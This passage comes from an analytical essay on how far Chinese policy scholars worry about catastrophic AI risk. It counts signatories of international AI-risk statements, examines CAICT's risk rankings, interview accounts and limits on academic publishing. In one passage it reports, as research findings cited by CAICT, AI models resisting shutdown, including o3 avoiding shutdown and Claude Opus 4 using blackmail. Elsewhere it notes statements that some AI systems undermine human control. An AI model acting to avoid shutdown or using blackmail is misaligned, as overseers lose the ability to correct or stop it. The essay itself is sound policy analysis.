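Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which seeks international red lines on AI, during the United Nations General Assembly session of September 2025. The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, urges governments to reach a political agreement with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. The organisers invite people "of significant standing or achievement" to apply, and review each application. The early total was 200, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, and the campaign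 now claims more than 300 prominent figures.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute's page dates the statement to 22 September. The statement has 134,015 signatures, but the institute publishes no breakdown by country alongside that total.

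The latest IDAIS statement came out of a 2026 meeting in London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes it as a warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Future of Life Institute published a Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026 but hides the number of signatories. That declaration is more about who benefits from AI than about catastrophe.

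### The counting rule

A person counts as based in mainland China if the list gives an employer there. This excludes people in Hong Kong and Taiwan, as well as Chinese citizens who work abroad, such as Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich who signed three of the four IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025. The count includes Fu Ying, for whom the IDAIS lists give no employer, because she was a Chinese vice minister. It also includes Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, on the assumption that he works at its Beijing offices.

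The table gives two figures for policy scholars. The strict figure covers researchers at a university, academy or think tank whose main subject is AI governance, law, security or international relations. The loose figure, in brackets, adds five people whose work is close to this:

- Fu Ying, the former diplomat.
- Zeng Yi, a scientist who also runs institutes for AI ethics and governance.
- Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI.
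- Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.
- Hu Naying, a colleague of Wei's who chairs an industry working group on AI security governance.

The lists have different dates. The IDAIS lists for 2023 to 2025 date from after the Shanghai meeting but before the London one. The extinction statement figure uses a later, longer list than the one published in May 2023, and the red lines figure includes people who signed after the launch. Where a count is given as "at least", the true number could be higher.

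| Text and date | What a signature endorses | All signatories | Mainland China | Policy scholars: strict (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stopping the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | At least 2 | At least 0 (1) |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | More than 370 at launch | At least 6 | At least 0 (2) |
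| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity | 19 | 4 | 0 (1) |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Banning AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks | 24 | 13 | 1 (3) |
| Science article, May 2024 | A plan for research and governance to manage extreme risks, including irreversible loss of control | 25 authors | 4 | 2 (2) |
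| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Treating AI safety as a global public good, with emergency agreements between states | 32 | 12 | 1 (3) |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurance from developers and verifiable global red lines, because some systems already undermine human control | 32 | 15 | 2 (6) |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent figures | 13 | 2 (4) |
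| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and has public support | 134,015 | Not counted | Not counted |
| IDAIS London, 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Not stated by Tsinghua | At least 2 | At least 0 (0) |

Some of these figures depend on small counting decisions. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, who is also at Tsinghua. Brian Tse was on the list that day too, but TechNode left him out, perhaps because he is not a researcher. The Center for AI Safety has since added Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Cai Hengjin, a computer scientist at Wuhan University. The figure of six covers only the several hundred names shown before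 the "Show More" button on the center's page.

Three more signers of the extinction statement might live in mainland China, but their employers (ByteDance, the AI company SenseTime and the phone maker HTC) all have staff in more than one place. Counting Hong Kong would add Bryan Druzin, an associate professor of law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who signed both the extinction statement and the red lines call. He might be a fourth policy scholar under the strict definition.

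The total of 32 signatories on the Venice list includes Zhang Ya-Qin, but one copy of the list omits him and has only 31 names. An analyst who used only that copy might have concluded that he had declined to sign. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, marks him as a signer, and Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) names him among the scientists who met in Venice.

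### Thirty-three people

The mainland China column adds up to 71 signatures, counting each Science author as a signer. After removing repeats, 33 people remain:

- Zhang Ya-Qin appears on eight texts.
- Andrew Yao appears on seven.
- Zeng Yi appears on six.
- Xue Lan appears on five.
- Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Brian Tse and Zhang Hongjiang appear on three each.
- Gao Qiqi, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Tang Jie, Tian Tian, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong and Zhan Xianyuan appear on two each.
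- The other 17 people appear once.

The first four account for 26 of the 71 signatures. Adding up the column without checking for repeated names would give 71 people instead of 33. The total of 33 is a minimum, because the pause letter, the extinction statement and the London declaration may have other Chinese signers, and the superintelligence statement is not included. Counting the three people with uncertain locations would bring the total to 36.

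Twenty-five of the 33 signatories signed at least one IDAIS statement. Of the other eight, two signed only the extinction statement, five signed only the red lines call, and one signed both.

### The policy scholars among them

Only three of the 33 people are policy scholars under the strict definition: Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi and Liang Zheng. Xue directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and Liang is its vice dean. Gao is a professor at Fudan's School of International Relations and Public Affairs. Under the loose definition, the total is eight.

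Two people who signed the red lines call are hard to classify. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Qi Jiayin as a professor at Guangzhou University, without giving a field, and Chen Tianhao as the founder of a Beijing law firm. This count excludes both, although Qi may work on AI governance. The list also includes a teacher at Guizhou Normal University and the general manager of a technology company in Tianjin. These four are the only mainland signers outside the sections for prominent and initial signatories, so few people in mainland China seem to have used the public form.

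Three policy scholars have each signed at least one of these texts. That is a fairly firm lower bound on how many publicly endorse these particular texts, because the signers are public figures who would presumably object if a campaign had used their names without permission.

The number of signatories is almost no evidence of what share of Chinese policy scholars are worried. Signature lists don't record who dismisses the risk, so the upper bound on the share is always 100%. If China had a hypothetical 600 scholars who write on AI policy, three signers would put the share between 0.5% and 100%. Counting all eight people who fit the loose definition would raise the lower bound to 1.3%. Narrowing the range much would take hundreds of signatures, more than an event for 30 people could produce.

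The three strict policy scholars also come from only two universities. None of the 33 signatories works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences or CICIR, the security think tank. The absence of people from these institutions may reflect who the organisers know, what the institutions allow, or what their staff believe, and the lists don't show which.

### What a signature commits someone to

A signature on one of these texts is weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. None of the signed statements gives a probability, so people with very different estimates could sign the same one, just as they could give the same answer to the yes-or-no question in the Strong AI survey. The extinction statement was kept short to make it easier for people to voice concern. It attracted a wide range of signers, but readers can learn less about each one from a short text.

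The extinction statement puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, so signing it is stronger evidence that someone gives the danger high priority than signing any of the other texts. But none of the three strict policy scholars is among its known signers. Xue, Gao and Liang signed texts that mostly call for international agreements, which are their professional subject. An expert on international governance may support an agreement because it would reduce tension between China and the United States, without having a strong opinion on whether AI will escape human control.

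Longer texts give people more reasons to sign. The pause letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so a signer might be worried only about the first two. The red lines call lists risks including engineered pandemics, manipulation of children, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. Its organisers say they are not asking people to endorse any specific red line, and that their explanations of the text may not match every signer's views. Their examples of possible red lines include bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance, but Xue's signature does not show which of these he supports.

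The IDAIS Beijing statement is more specific because it names the abilities that signers want to prohibit. But it covers both AI that seeks power for itself and AI that helps a person build a weapon, so a security scholar who cared only about weapons could sign it in good conscience.

Signers in Shanghai went further than saying what governments should do. They also endorsed the factual claim that some current AI systems have shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Gao, Wei and Hu all signed. Four months later, Wei and Hu's employer, CAICT, published the report that gave loss of control over AGI medium-low priority. The two positions are compatible, since a system can resist correction in a laboratory test long before it is dangerous outside one, but a reader who had seen only the Shanghai list would probably have expected CAICT to rank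 the problem higher.

Only the London declaration gives a date for a danger, warning that within a year people with minimal technical skill will have some of a state's cyberattack abilities. It treats loss of control as one of the broader challenges still ahead. Because the London and Shanghai texts are about different dangers, someone who signed in London but not in Shanghai may not have changed their mind, and a rise or fall in the number of Chinese signers between the two meetings would not show a change in how worried people are.

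A signature is also weak evidence of how much the signer contributed. Participants at an IDAIS meeting talk for a day or more before a text appears, and then everyone is asked to sign it. Refusing in front of colleagues who have just reached a consensus is awkward, and someone with mild doubts may decide that the wording is good enough. Signing also has benefits for academics. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

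### Why a name may be missing

One reason a scholar might not have signed is that they disagreed with the statement. Dong Ting, who argues that countries and companies define AI risk to suit themselves and that an agreed framework is unnecessary, would probably object to most of these texts. A scholar who thinks extinction is science fiction would have no reason to sign the extinction statement.

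But some people who are not on a list clearly share its concerns, so absence is not reliable evidence of doubt. Andrew Yao was not among the Chinese signers that TechNode named when the extinction statement appeared. Five months later he helped convene the first IDAIS meeting and signed its warning about unacceptable risks to humanity. Gao Wen, who wrote about human extinction for party newspapers, is not among the 33. Neither is Zhou Hui, the lawyer at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who wants the State Council to be able to suspend dangerous technologies.

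Zhou Bowen's absence from the list of signatories is more puzzling. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to host the 2025 meeting, and the organisers name him as a prominent participant. Two of his researchers signed the statement. He was invited, so lack of an invitation doesn't explain his absence, but he may have disagreed with a sentence, left early, or preferred not to commit his laboratory.

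Most policy scholars probably never had the chance to sign an IDAIS statement. The number of Chinese signatures depends heavily on where the meeting is held and who hosts it. People based in mainland China made up 21% of signers at Oxford and 38% in Venice, compared with 54% in Beijing and 47% in Shanghai. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the Beijing meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), and three of the 13 mainland signers there were current or former leaders of the academy. Five of the 15 mainland signers in Shanghai held posts at one of the two Chinese host institutions. If a law school had hosted one of these meetings, more lawyers would probably have signed.

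Language matters for statements that anyone can sign. The Future of Life Institute offers its pause letter in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Chinese. In the anonymous poll that Zeng Yi and his colleagues ran in China soon after the letter appeared, over 150 people supported the pause, and most of them presumably never signed the letter.

Some scholars may also agree with a text but hesitate to sign it, because a private comment commits them to much less than joining a permanent public list beside American executives and campaigners. The risk probably varies. A Chinese scholar who signs at a meeting in Beijing, with officials due to attend the next day, can assume that the event has some approval, while one who signs a foreign organisation's petition alone has no such reassurance. This could explain why IDAIS has a much higher share of Chinese signers than the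 red lines call, though the guest lists could also explain the difference.

### A small circle, or a well-placed group

The same names keep appearing on this short list, and one reading is that concern about catastrophic AI risk in China belongs to a small circle of people who know each other and attend the same meetings. The figures partly support this, since four people provide more than a third of the signatures and a single series of meetings produced most of the names. Anyone of standing could apply to sign the red lines call, which made it a test of whether concern extended further, but it added only one policy scholar on the strict definition, Liang Zheng, who works at Xue Lan's institute. Reports that "Chinese experts" have again called for action may therefore describe much the same people each time.

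On the second reading, who signed matters more than how many did. Fu Ying was a vice minister, and Zeng Yi sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and, as MIRI notes, told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Wei Kai runs a ministry's institute. Carnegie researchers identified Xue, Yao and Fu as the key figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association. Eight well-connected signers could be stronger evidence that warnings about catastrophe reach people with power than 200 lecturers at provincial universities would be.

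Unlike the first reading, the second is weakened by how IDAIS chooses participants. Its organisers invite people because they are prominent, so the lists would consist of prominent people whether or not concern was concentrated among them. Concern could be as common among junior scholars, or far more common, and the lists would look the same. Access to officials also does not guarantee influence over policy. The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but organisers have an incentive to say so, and in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a coordinated slowdown as fearmongering.

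The group of signatories has grown, though mostly with scientists. The Shanghai list added six people who had not signed any of the earlier texts. Wei and Hu were the first signatories from CAICT, and the other four were two university computer scientists, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a company founder. Policy scholars may be joining more slowly because fewer of them are worried, or because scientists draw up the guest lists. It would be easier to judge which if the organisers published the names of everyone they invited. Those names would also show what share of the invited policy scholars signed, which none of the current counts can show, though that share would still not represent the profession.

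## Think-tank reports, interviews and accounts of dialogues

Signing a statement on AI risk doesn't show how a scholar ranks catastrophe against AI's other dangers, and few published statements include such a ranking. Think tanks sometimes rank the risks, because officials who ask for advice usually want to know which to deal with first. Interviews and closed meetings can reveal views that scholars don't publish, but only those of people whom foreign researchers manage to meet.

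### CAICT's priorities

The clearest ranking comes from CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, in the report of 24 November 2025 that gave loss of control over AGI a medium-low priority. According to AI Safety in China, the three criteria (severity, likelihood and technological maturity) sort risks into four tiers:

| Priority | How CAICT grades the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already visible in current systems | None given |
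| Medium | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Early-stage, or limited in reach | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

Nobody has a proof of concept for AGI, and that alone might have put its dangers in the bottom tier. CAICT presumably ranked them higher because they would be severe, so it does not treat them as fantasy.

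Still, the scheme counts against distant dangers twice, because an immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon, so the grade for maturity largely repeats the grade for likelihood. CAICT grades in words, but made-up scores from 1 to 5 show how much this could matter. If loss of control scores 5 for severity and 1 each for likelihood and maturity, it totals 7. If chatbot leaks score 2 for severity and 5 each for likelihood and maturity, they total 12. Without maturity, the totals are 6 and 7. Two researchers with identical beliefs about AGI could therefore put it in different tiers if they used different schemes.

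CAICT has also put much more work into testing present dangers. When it tested 15 coding models, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. Its evidence on self-awareness includes a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. That case is weak evidence, since computers routinely exchange data in formats people can't read.

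The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This surprised the newsletter's editors, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks. The omission does not necessarily mean that these risks rank last.

### Two similar reports

CAICT published another long report on AI *anquan* soon afterwards, and foreign readers can easily confuse the two. The newer report has 2025 in its title but is dated January 2026, and its chapter on risks contains no ranking. Ding translated part of it in issue 343 of his newsletter, ChinAI. Issue 351 covers the November report, which does contain the ranking. ChinAI gives the November report's length as 40 pages and AI Safety in China gives it as 58, but both describe the same tests of 15 coding models with the same results: one model at "controllable" risk, three at low, nine at medium and two at high.

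CAICT's January report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), seems more worried in tone. It lists "technological loss of control" (技术失控) among the problems that fixed defences cannot handle. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown up to 84% of the time.

They also write that companies will find it hard to calculate the probability of AI contributing to chemical or biological weapons. Two months earlier, CAICT had used likelihood as one of its three criteria. The positions are compatible, because a think tank can judge something unlikely without being able to calculate its probability. But CAICT's likelihood grades are probably rough judgements, and another team there might have graded differently.

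Engineers have also tried to grade AI risks. In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed real security incidents with the help of AI and human experts, then sorted the main risks of language models into high, medium and low. They used a modified version of DREAD, a method from software security. The standard version scores how much damage an attack would do, how many users it would affect, and how easily attackers could discover the flaw, exploit it and repeat the attack. These criteria suit flaws in existing software much better than a future AGI.

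One co-author is Fang Binxing, the network security scientist whom Wasil and Durgin quoted. Another is Qi Jiayin, apparently the Guangzhou University professor who signed the red lines call. If so, Qi works on AI security, though it's still unclear whether Qi counts as a policy scholar.

### Warnings and omissions elsewhere

Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cyber security at CICIR, a leading national-security think tank. In an interview on US–China technology competition, which Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, she warned of two global dangers: people losing control of advanced, self-learning AI, and great powers misjudging each other amid technological uncertainty and sliding into a confrontation nobody could stop. She did not rank the two or estimate their probability.

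Li cited the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, who had compared the danger of losing control of AI to pandemics. Much of the interview criticises the United States, which Li accuses of planning cognitive warfare and of treating China's rise as a "tech war". Her warning shows that a senior CICIR scholar is willing to raise loss of control in public, but it's harder to tell whether she thinks about it much when she isn't discussing American policy.

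Yao et al. (2026), at Fudan, emphasize development. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report for that year's World AI Conference, they call security risks "a bottom-line issue" but expect access to AI and help for poorer countries to take up more of the agenda. (The lead author is Yao Xu, not the computer scientist Andrew Yao.) In the summary, they warn of an "intelligence divide" between rich and poor countries but do not mention loss of control. One of the report's four parts covers security risks, though, and they want clear red lines on them.

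The first part of the Fudan report opens with a quotation from Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, who calls AI "the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe". The team probably chose it as a grand opening rather than because they are unworried by extinction, though Sutton is known for welcoming the idea that AI might succeed humanity. The 13-person team included Jiang Tianjiao, who writes about AI and nuclear stability, so at least one member has thought about catastrophe. Eight of the others were research assistants.

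Tsinghua's glossary has no ranking because it is meant to define terms. Li Qiang's entry on loss of control bases its definition on a scenario from the government-backed safety framework in which AI becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. Tsinghua CISS attributes all four of the entry's recommended measures to that framework.

Li's own contribution is to borrow two tests from international law, which courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group:

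- A state has "overall control" if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as funding, training or equipping it.
- A state has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the acts in question.

Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system". Suppose a company trains an AI agent, gives it tools and plans its work, and the agent then breaks into another firm's computers without being told to. The company would still have overall control of the agent but would have lost effective control. A scholar who used the "effective control" test would find loss of control far more often than one who used the "overall control" test, even if they agreed on every fact.

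### Whose opinion an institutional report expresses

A think-tank report may not match the views of any one of its authors. The January report carries CAICT's name, and its copyright notice requires anyone who uses its text or opinions to credit the institute. According to Ding, the report's four authors are affiliated with CAICT, the China AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT thanks 12 organisations for guidance or help, eight of them companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. One of the other four is the law institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where Zhou Hui works. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether Zhou, who wants the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous AI, had any part in the report.

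Drafting by committee tends to remove strong opinions. If ten people can each strike out a sentence, and each independently has an 80% chance of accepting a blunt warning about extinction, the warning has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving. A blunt dismissal could be struck out in the same way. A moderate report could therefore come from a group in which most people were willing to warn of extinction, or from one in which nearly everyone thought the idea silly.

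Hu Naying of CAICT signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai and is a listed contributor to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. According to AI Safety in China, the report warns of risks to "even human survival" and proposes international rules for suspending risky experiments and halting deployment. But the list covers people who supplied "contents or comments", so Hu may have written a chapter or only suggested a minor correction, and the listing reveals little about Hu's own views.

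Sponsors influence the content too. CAICT belongs to the ministry responsible for industry, and in January the drafters presented unsolved safety problems mainly as an obstacle to AI's benefits. They described a worldwide shift from broad risks to practical ones, and saw pragmatism in France's decision to rename its AI "safety" summit an "action" summit. China's internet regulator organises the World Internet Conference. AI Safety in China points out that official accounts of the 2025 conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety, so the concern about human survival seems to have come from the experts, not the sponsor.

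Official wording spreads from one document to the next. The fear that AI might become self-aware appears in the government-backed framework, CAICT's November report and Li's glossary entry, but these are not three independent opinions. An author's departures from the official wording, such as Li's legal tests, are more informative.

Signed academic articles are easier to attribute, even when the state pays for the research. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) thank a state research fund but take responsibility for the text themselves. Both are associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's school of international and public affairs, which makes them policy scholars.

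Su and Jia argue that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons overlook how differently the two technologies work and cause harm, and wrongly treat AI as a repeat of the Cold War in which only China and the United States matter. They accept that AI poses international security risks and want global cooperation on them. They would probably dislike the extinction statement's comparison with nuclear war, but it would be a mistake to count them as unconcerned.

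### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The most detailed interview-based study is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. Its subject is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of experts launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

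The Association is a network of existing institutions that uses an address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, and its website appeared to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest this may reflect a wish to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. This possible difference in emphasis matters when its English publications are used as evidence of Chinese opinion.

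Singer and colleagues conclude that the Association gave a platform to experts who "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic AI risk. They profile Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, whose public records support this conclusion. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue chaired an advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. He was outspoken both in China and abroad, so he was not simply telling foreigners what they wanted to hear.

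Ambition is another possible motive. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's official AI safety institute, and some set up websites that claimed the role. Experts who wanted the position had a reason to sound worried about frontier risks. But Zeng had signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and Yao had helped to convene the Oxford dialogue that October, before Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes in November. Other experts may have joined the cause later because it had become a route to influence.

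The sincerity of these four is weak evidence of what other scholars think, and only Xue is clearly a policy scholar. Singer and colleagues describe the Association as representing "a minority position" in a policy world that still focuses on growth and competitiveness. They suspect that the government backed it mostly to have a seat in international discussions. Four months later, the three researchers warned in AI Frontiers against treating China's progress as evidence of great concern, because its AI safety work was still far less mature than America's. They also noted that the Association had so far done little of substance.

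### Shanghai, July 2026

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, an American organisation, collects accounts by visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Each contributor writes a separate section, and they don't all agree. Alvin Wang Graylin judged that proposals framed around loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction" in China. He expected more interest in joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

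Graylin based his account on conversations about regulators and companies. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Leading AI companies generally treated safety as obeying government rules, which they already found burdensome. Loss of control over AI was largely missing from their priorities, though he noticed some safety institutions paying it more attention.

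Paul Triolo spent more time on those institutions and was more optimistic. He thought Xi Jinping's remarks on safety at the opening were groundbreaking, and that Chinese discussion of *anquan* was beginning to extend to loss of control. He described a division of labour in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tests for advanced models, while groups in Beijing work on which risks to test for and why. These groups include Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue directs, and Zeng's institute, which studies catastrophic and existential risks.

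Graylin's pessimism and the Carnegie judgement can both be right, because the Carnegie researchers were describing a few professors and a retired diplomat who had spent years warning about AI, while Graylin was predicting how officials and companies would react to a proposal. Xue could be sincerely worried about losing control of AI and also agree with Graylin that a treaty on it would make no progress. The reactions Graylin expects might even encourage a worried scholar to write about bioterrorism instead, and the scholar's articles would then be misleading about their main fear.

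Neither account includes an estimate of how many policy scholars are worried. The people Graylin met could have held views typical of regulators and companies but not of law faculties.

### What private conversations are worth

People may be franker in private. A company manager is unlikely to write an article calling China's safety rules a burden, but several people said so to Graylin. Scholars might likewise say in private that they find talk of extinction absurd, or that it frightens them more than they admit in print.

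But people often want something from their conversations with visiting Americans. The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several people also told him that American limits on advanced chips make AI less safe, because companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. They may believe this, but the argument also suits companies that want the chips.

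Graylin's visit also shows how interviews can miss facts. Heads of AI companies told him that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing their models openly. In the same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin offers three explanations: the companies didn't know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than a general move away from open models. If company heads can be uninformed about a policy that directly affects their business, a professor's account of what "Chinese experts" think needs at least as much caution.

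Graylin reports that several people suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety tests modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Because they raised the idea themselves, this is better evidence of interest than polite agreement with an American proposal would be. However, they may want common tests for ordinary reasons such as trade, rather than out of concern about catastrophic risk.

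People speak less frankly in on-the-record interviews, but readers can check what they said. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance published a long interview, recommended by ChinAI, with Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who led work on one of the two draft AI laws. Zhang said that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular adversarial testing and mainly depend on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Her account identifies a weakness in the system but doesn't show how likely she thinks a disaster is.

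International discussions also have few Chinese participants. Organisers tend to invite people who speak English, can travel and already know foreigners, and those people recommend their friends. AI Frontiers names seven leaders of the Association, at least five of whom have also signed one of the public risk statements. Fu Ying also leads Tsinghua's CISS, which has held the Track 2 talks with Brookings. A foreign researcher who read the statements, interviewed the Association's leaders and attended the talks would have come across some of the same people in all three.

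Statisticians have a formula for how much such clustering reduces the information in a sample. If a researcher interviews *n* people in circles of *m* people each, and opinions within a circle have a correlation of ρ, the interviews are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Forty interviews in four circles of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between views within each circle, would give about as much information as seven independent interviews (40 / 5.5). Even this figure assumes that the researcher chose the circles at random, but a foreigner is much more likely to start with the circle that already takes part in international AI safety meetings.

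Most Track 2 talks also publish little. The CISS–Brookings dialogue is unusual in having produced definitions, and CISS published parts of its glossary in March and December 2025. Two more CISS scholars, Xiao Qian and Da Wei, reviewed and approved the December part, so by then Li's text was no longer a private remark. Foreign participants' accounts would be most useful if they recorded disagreements between Chinese scholars, because delegations usually try to present a common position.

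Interviewers could also ask scholars about their colleagues, with questions such as "Of the ten people you work with most closely, how many worry about losing control of AI?" This would provide information about people who never meet foreigners. Informed scholars sometimes volunteer this kind of estimate. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui acknowledges in his essay on AI legislation that China's legal scholars have not reached a consensus on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. His admission is credible because it weakens his own case for such a law. Answers about colleagues would still be imperfect, since people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, and a scholar may not know what a quiet colleague thinks.

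## What scholars can say in public, and how that limits the evidence

Almost everything known about Chinese scholars' views of AI risk comes from what they were willing to say, write or sign. Because they work under political limits on publishing, research funding and travel, they may keep quiet about their views. They may also state views they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. False statements are harder for an analyst to detect than silence because they look exactly like sincere ones.

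Most of the documented limits apply to every subject, and only a few are specific to AI. There appears to be no public record of a Chinese policy scholar being censored or punished for an opinion about catastrophic AI risk. Most claims about how the limits affect this debate are therefore inferred from other subjects.

### Limits on every subject

In May 2021 the Central Propaganda Department and the education and science ministries jointly issued a policy, *关于推动学术期刊繁荣发展的意见* ("Opinions on Promoting the Flourishing of Academic Journals"). It calls journals an important front for spreading ideas and culture, and requires them to keep to the correct political direction and serve the Party's overall work. The same passage repeats the old slogan about letting a hundred schools of thought contend.

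Editors have to apply such language to particular articles. Yang Jing and Wu Xiaogeng (2024), who work in the journals office of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, recommend that science journals prevent "ideological risks" through closer links with Party organisations, stricter gatekeeping, staff training and competitions, and more sharing of smart tools.

An editor could use these rules to turn down an article that blamed Chinese officials for reckless AI development. The rules would be harder to use against an article on how to control superintelligence. The international relations articles by Qi Haotian and by Su and Jia show that journals print discussions of serious AI risk. Outsiders can't count the articles that journals rejected or the sentences that authors removed before submitting. The removed sentences may be the larger loss.

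State funding comes with similar conditions. In its notice about the National Social Science Fund's 2026 grants, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics tells applicants that projects must keep to the correct political direction and better serve the work of the Party and the state. But Sun Yat-sen University's *2026年国家社会科学基金年度项目新变化解析及常见问题释疑* (2026), a guide for applicants, explains that the fund lists only broad directions, does not issue topic guides for individual disciplines, and wants applicants to devise their own titles. Titles should avoid causing "ambiguity or controversy" (歧义或争议).

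The National Social Science Fund of China's list of priority research directions for 2026, *2026年国家社会科学基金年度项目重点研究方向* (2026), includes "AI development and governance", the ethics of science and technology, and the effects of digital technology on jobs and social structure. A scholar could propose a study of loss of control under the first of these. A proposal to show that China should halt its most advanced AI projects would fit less well, because it could easily count as controversial.

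The National Social Science Fund of China sets more specific topics for its larger grants, but their meaning is not always clear. Its *2025年国家社科基金重大项目招标选题* (2025), a list of topics open to tender, includes "value alignment of generative AI" (生成式人工智能的价值观对齐). The winning team might study how to stop a powerful system from pursuing harmful goals, or how to make chatbots conform to "core socialist values". Either way, the state was willing to fund alignment research, so a Chinese scholar's article on the subject may reflect the availability of grant money as well as private worry.

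### Foreign access to Chinese journals

Some foreign users also lost access in 2023 to parts of CNKI, the database behind most of the article counts. The restriction began on 1 April and covered theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) attributes it to an apparent directive from the security services. *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023), a notice from Hong Kong Baptist University's library, gives the supplier's explanation that CNKI had to comply with new rules on sending data abroad.

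The two explanations may overlap. South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* reports that China's internet regulator was already investigating CNKI because it held sensitive information about major projects and core technologies. AI could plausibly count as a core technology, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the authorities were trying to hide debates about its risks.

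The suspension probably did little harm to counts of journal articles, because the Hong Kong notice lists the full-text journal database among those that would stay open. Access to theses and proceedings returned by April 2024, according to East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), which comes from CNKI's foreign distributor and includes later updates, and Stanford Libraries' *Chinese electronic resources* confirms this. For about a year, many foreign researchers would have had trouble reading what Chinese doctoral students wrote about AI just after ChatGPT appeared. They can read it now, but bibliographies compiled in 2023 may omit it.

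### When a safe subject becomes sensitive

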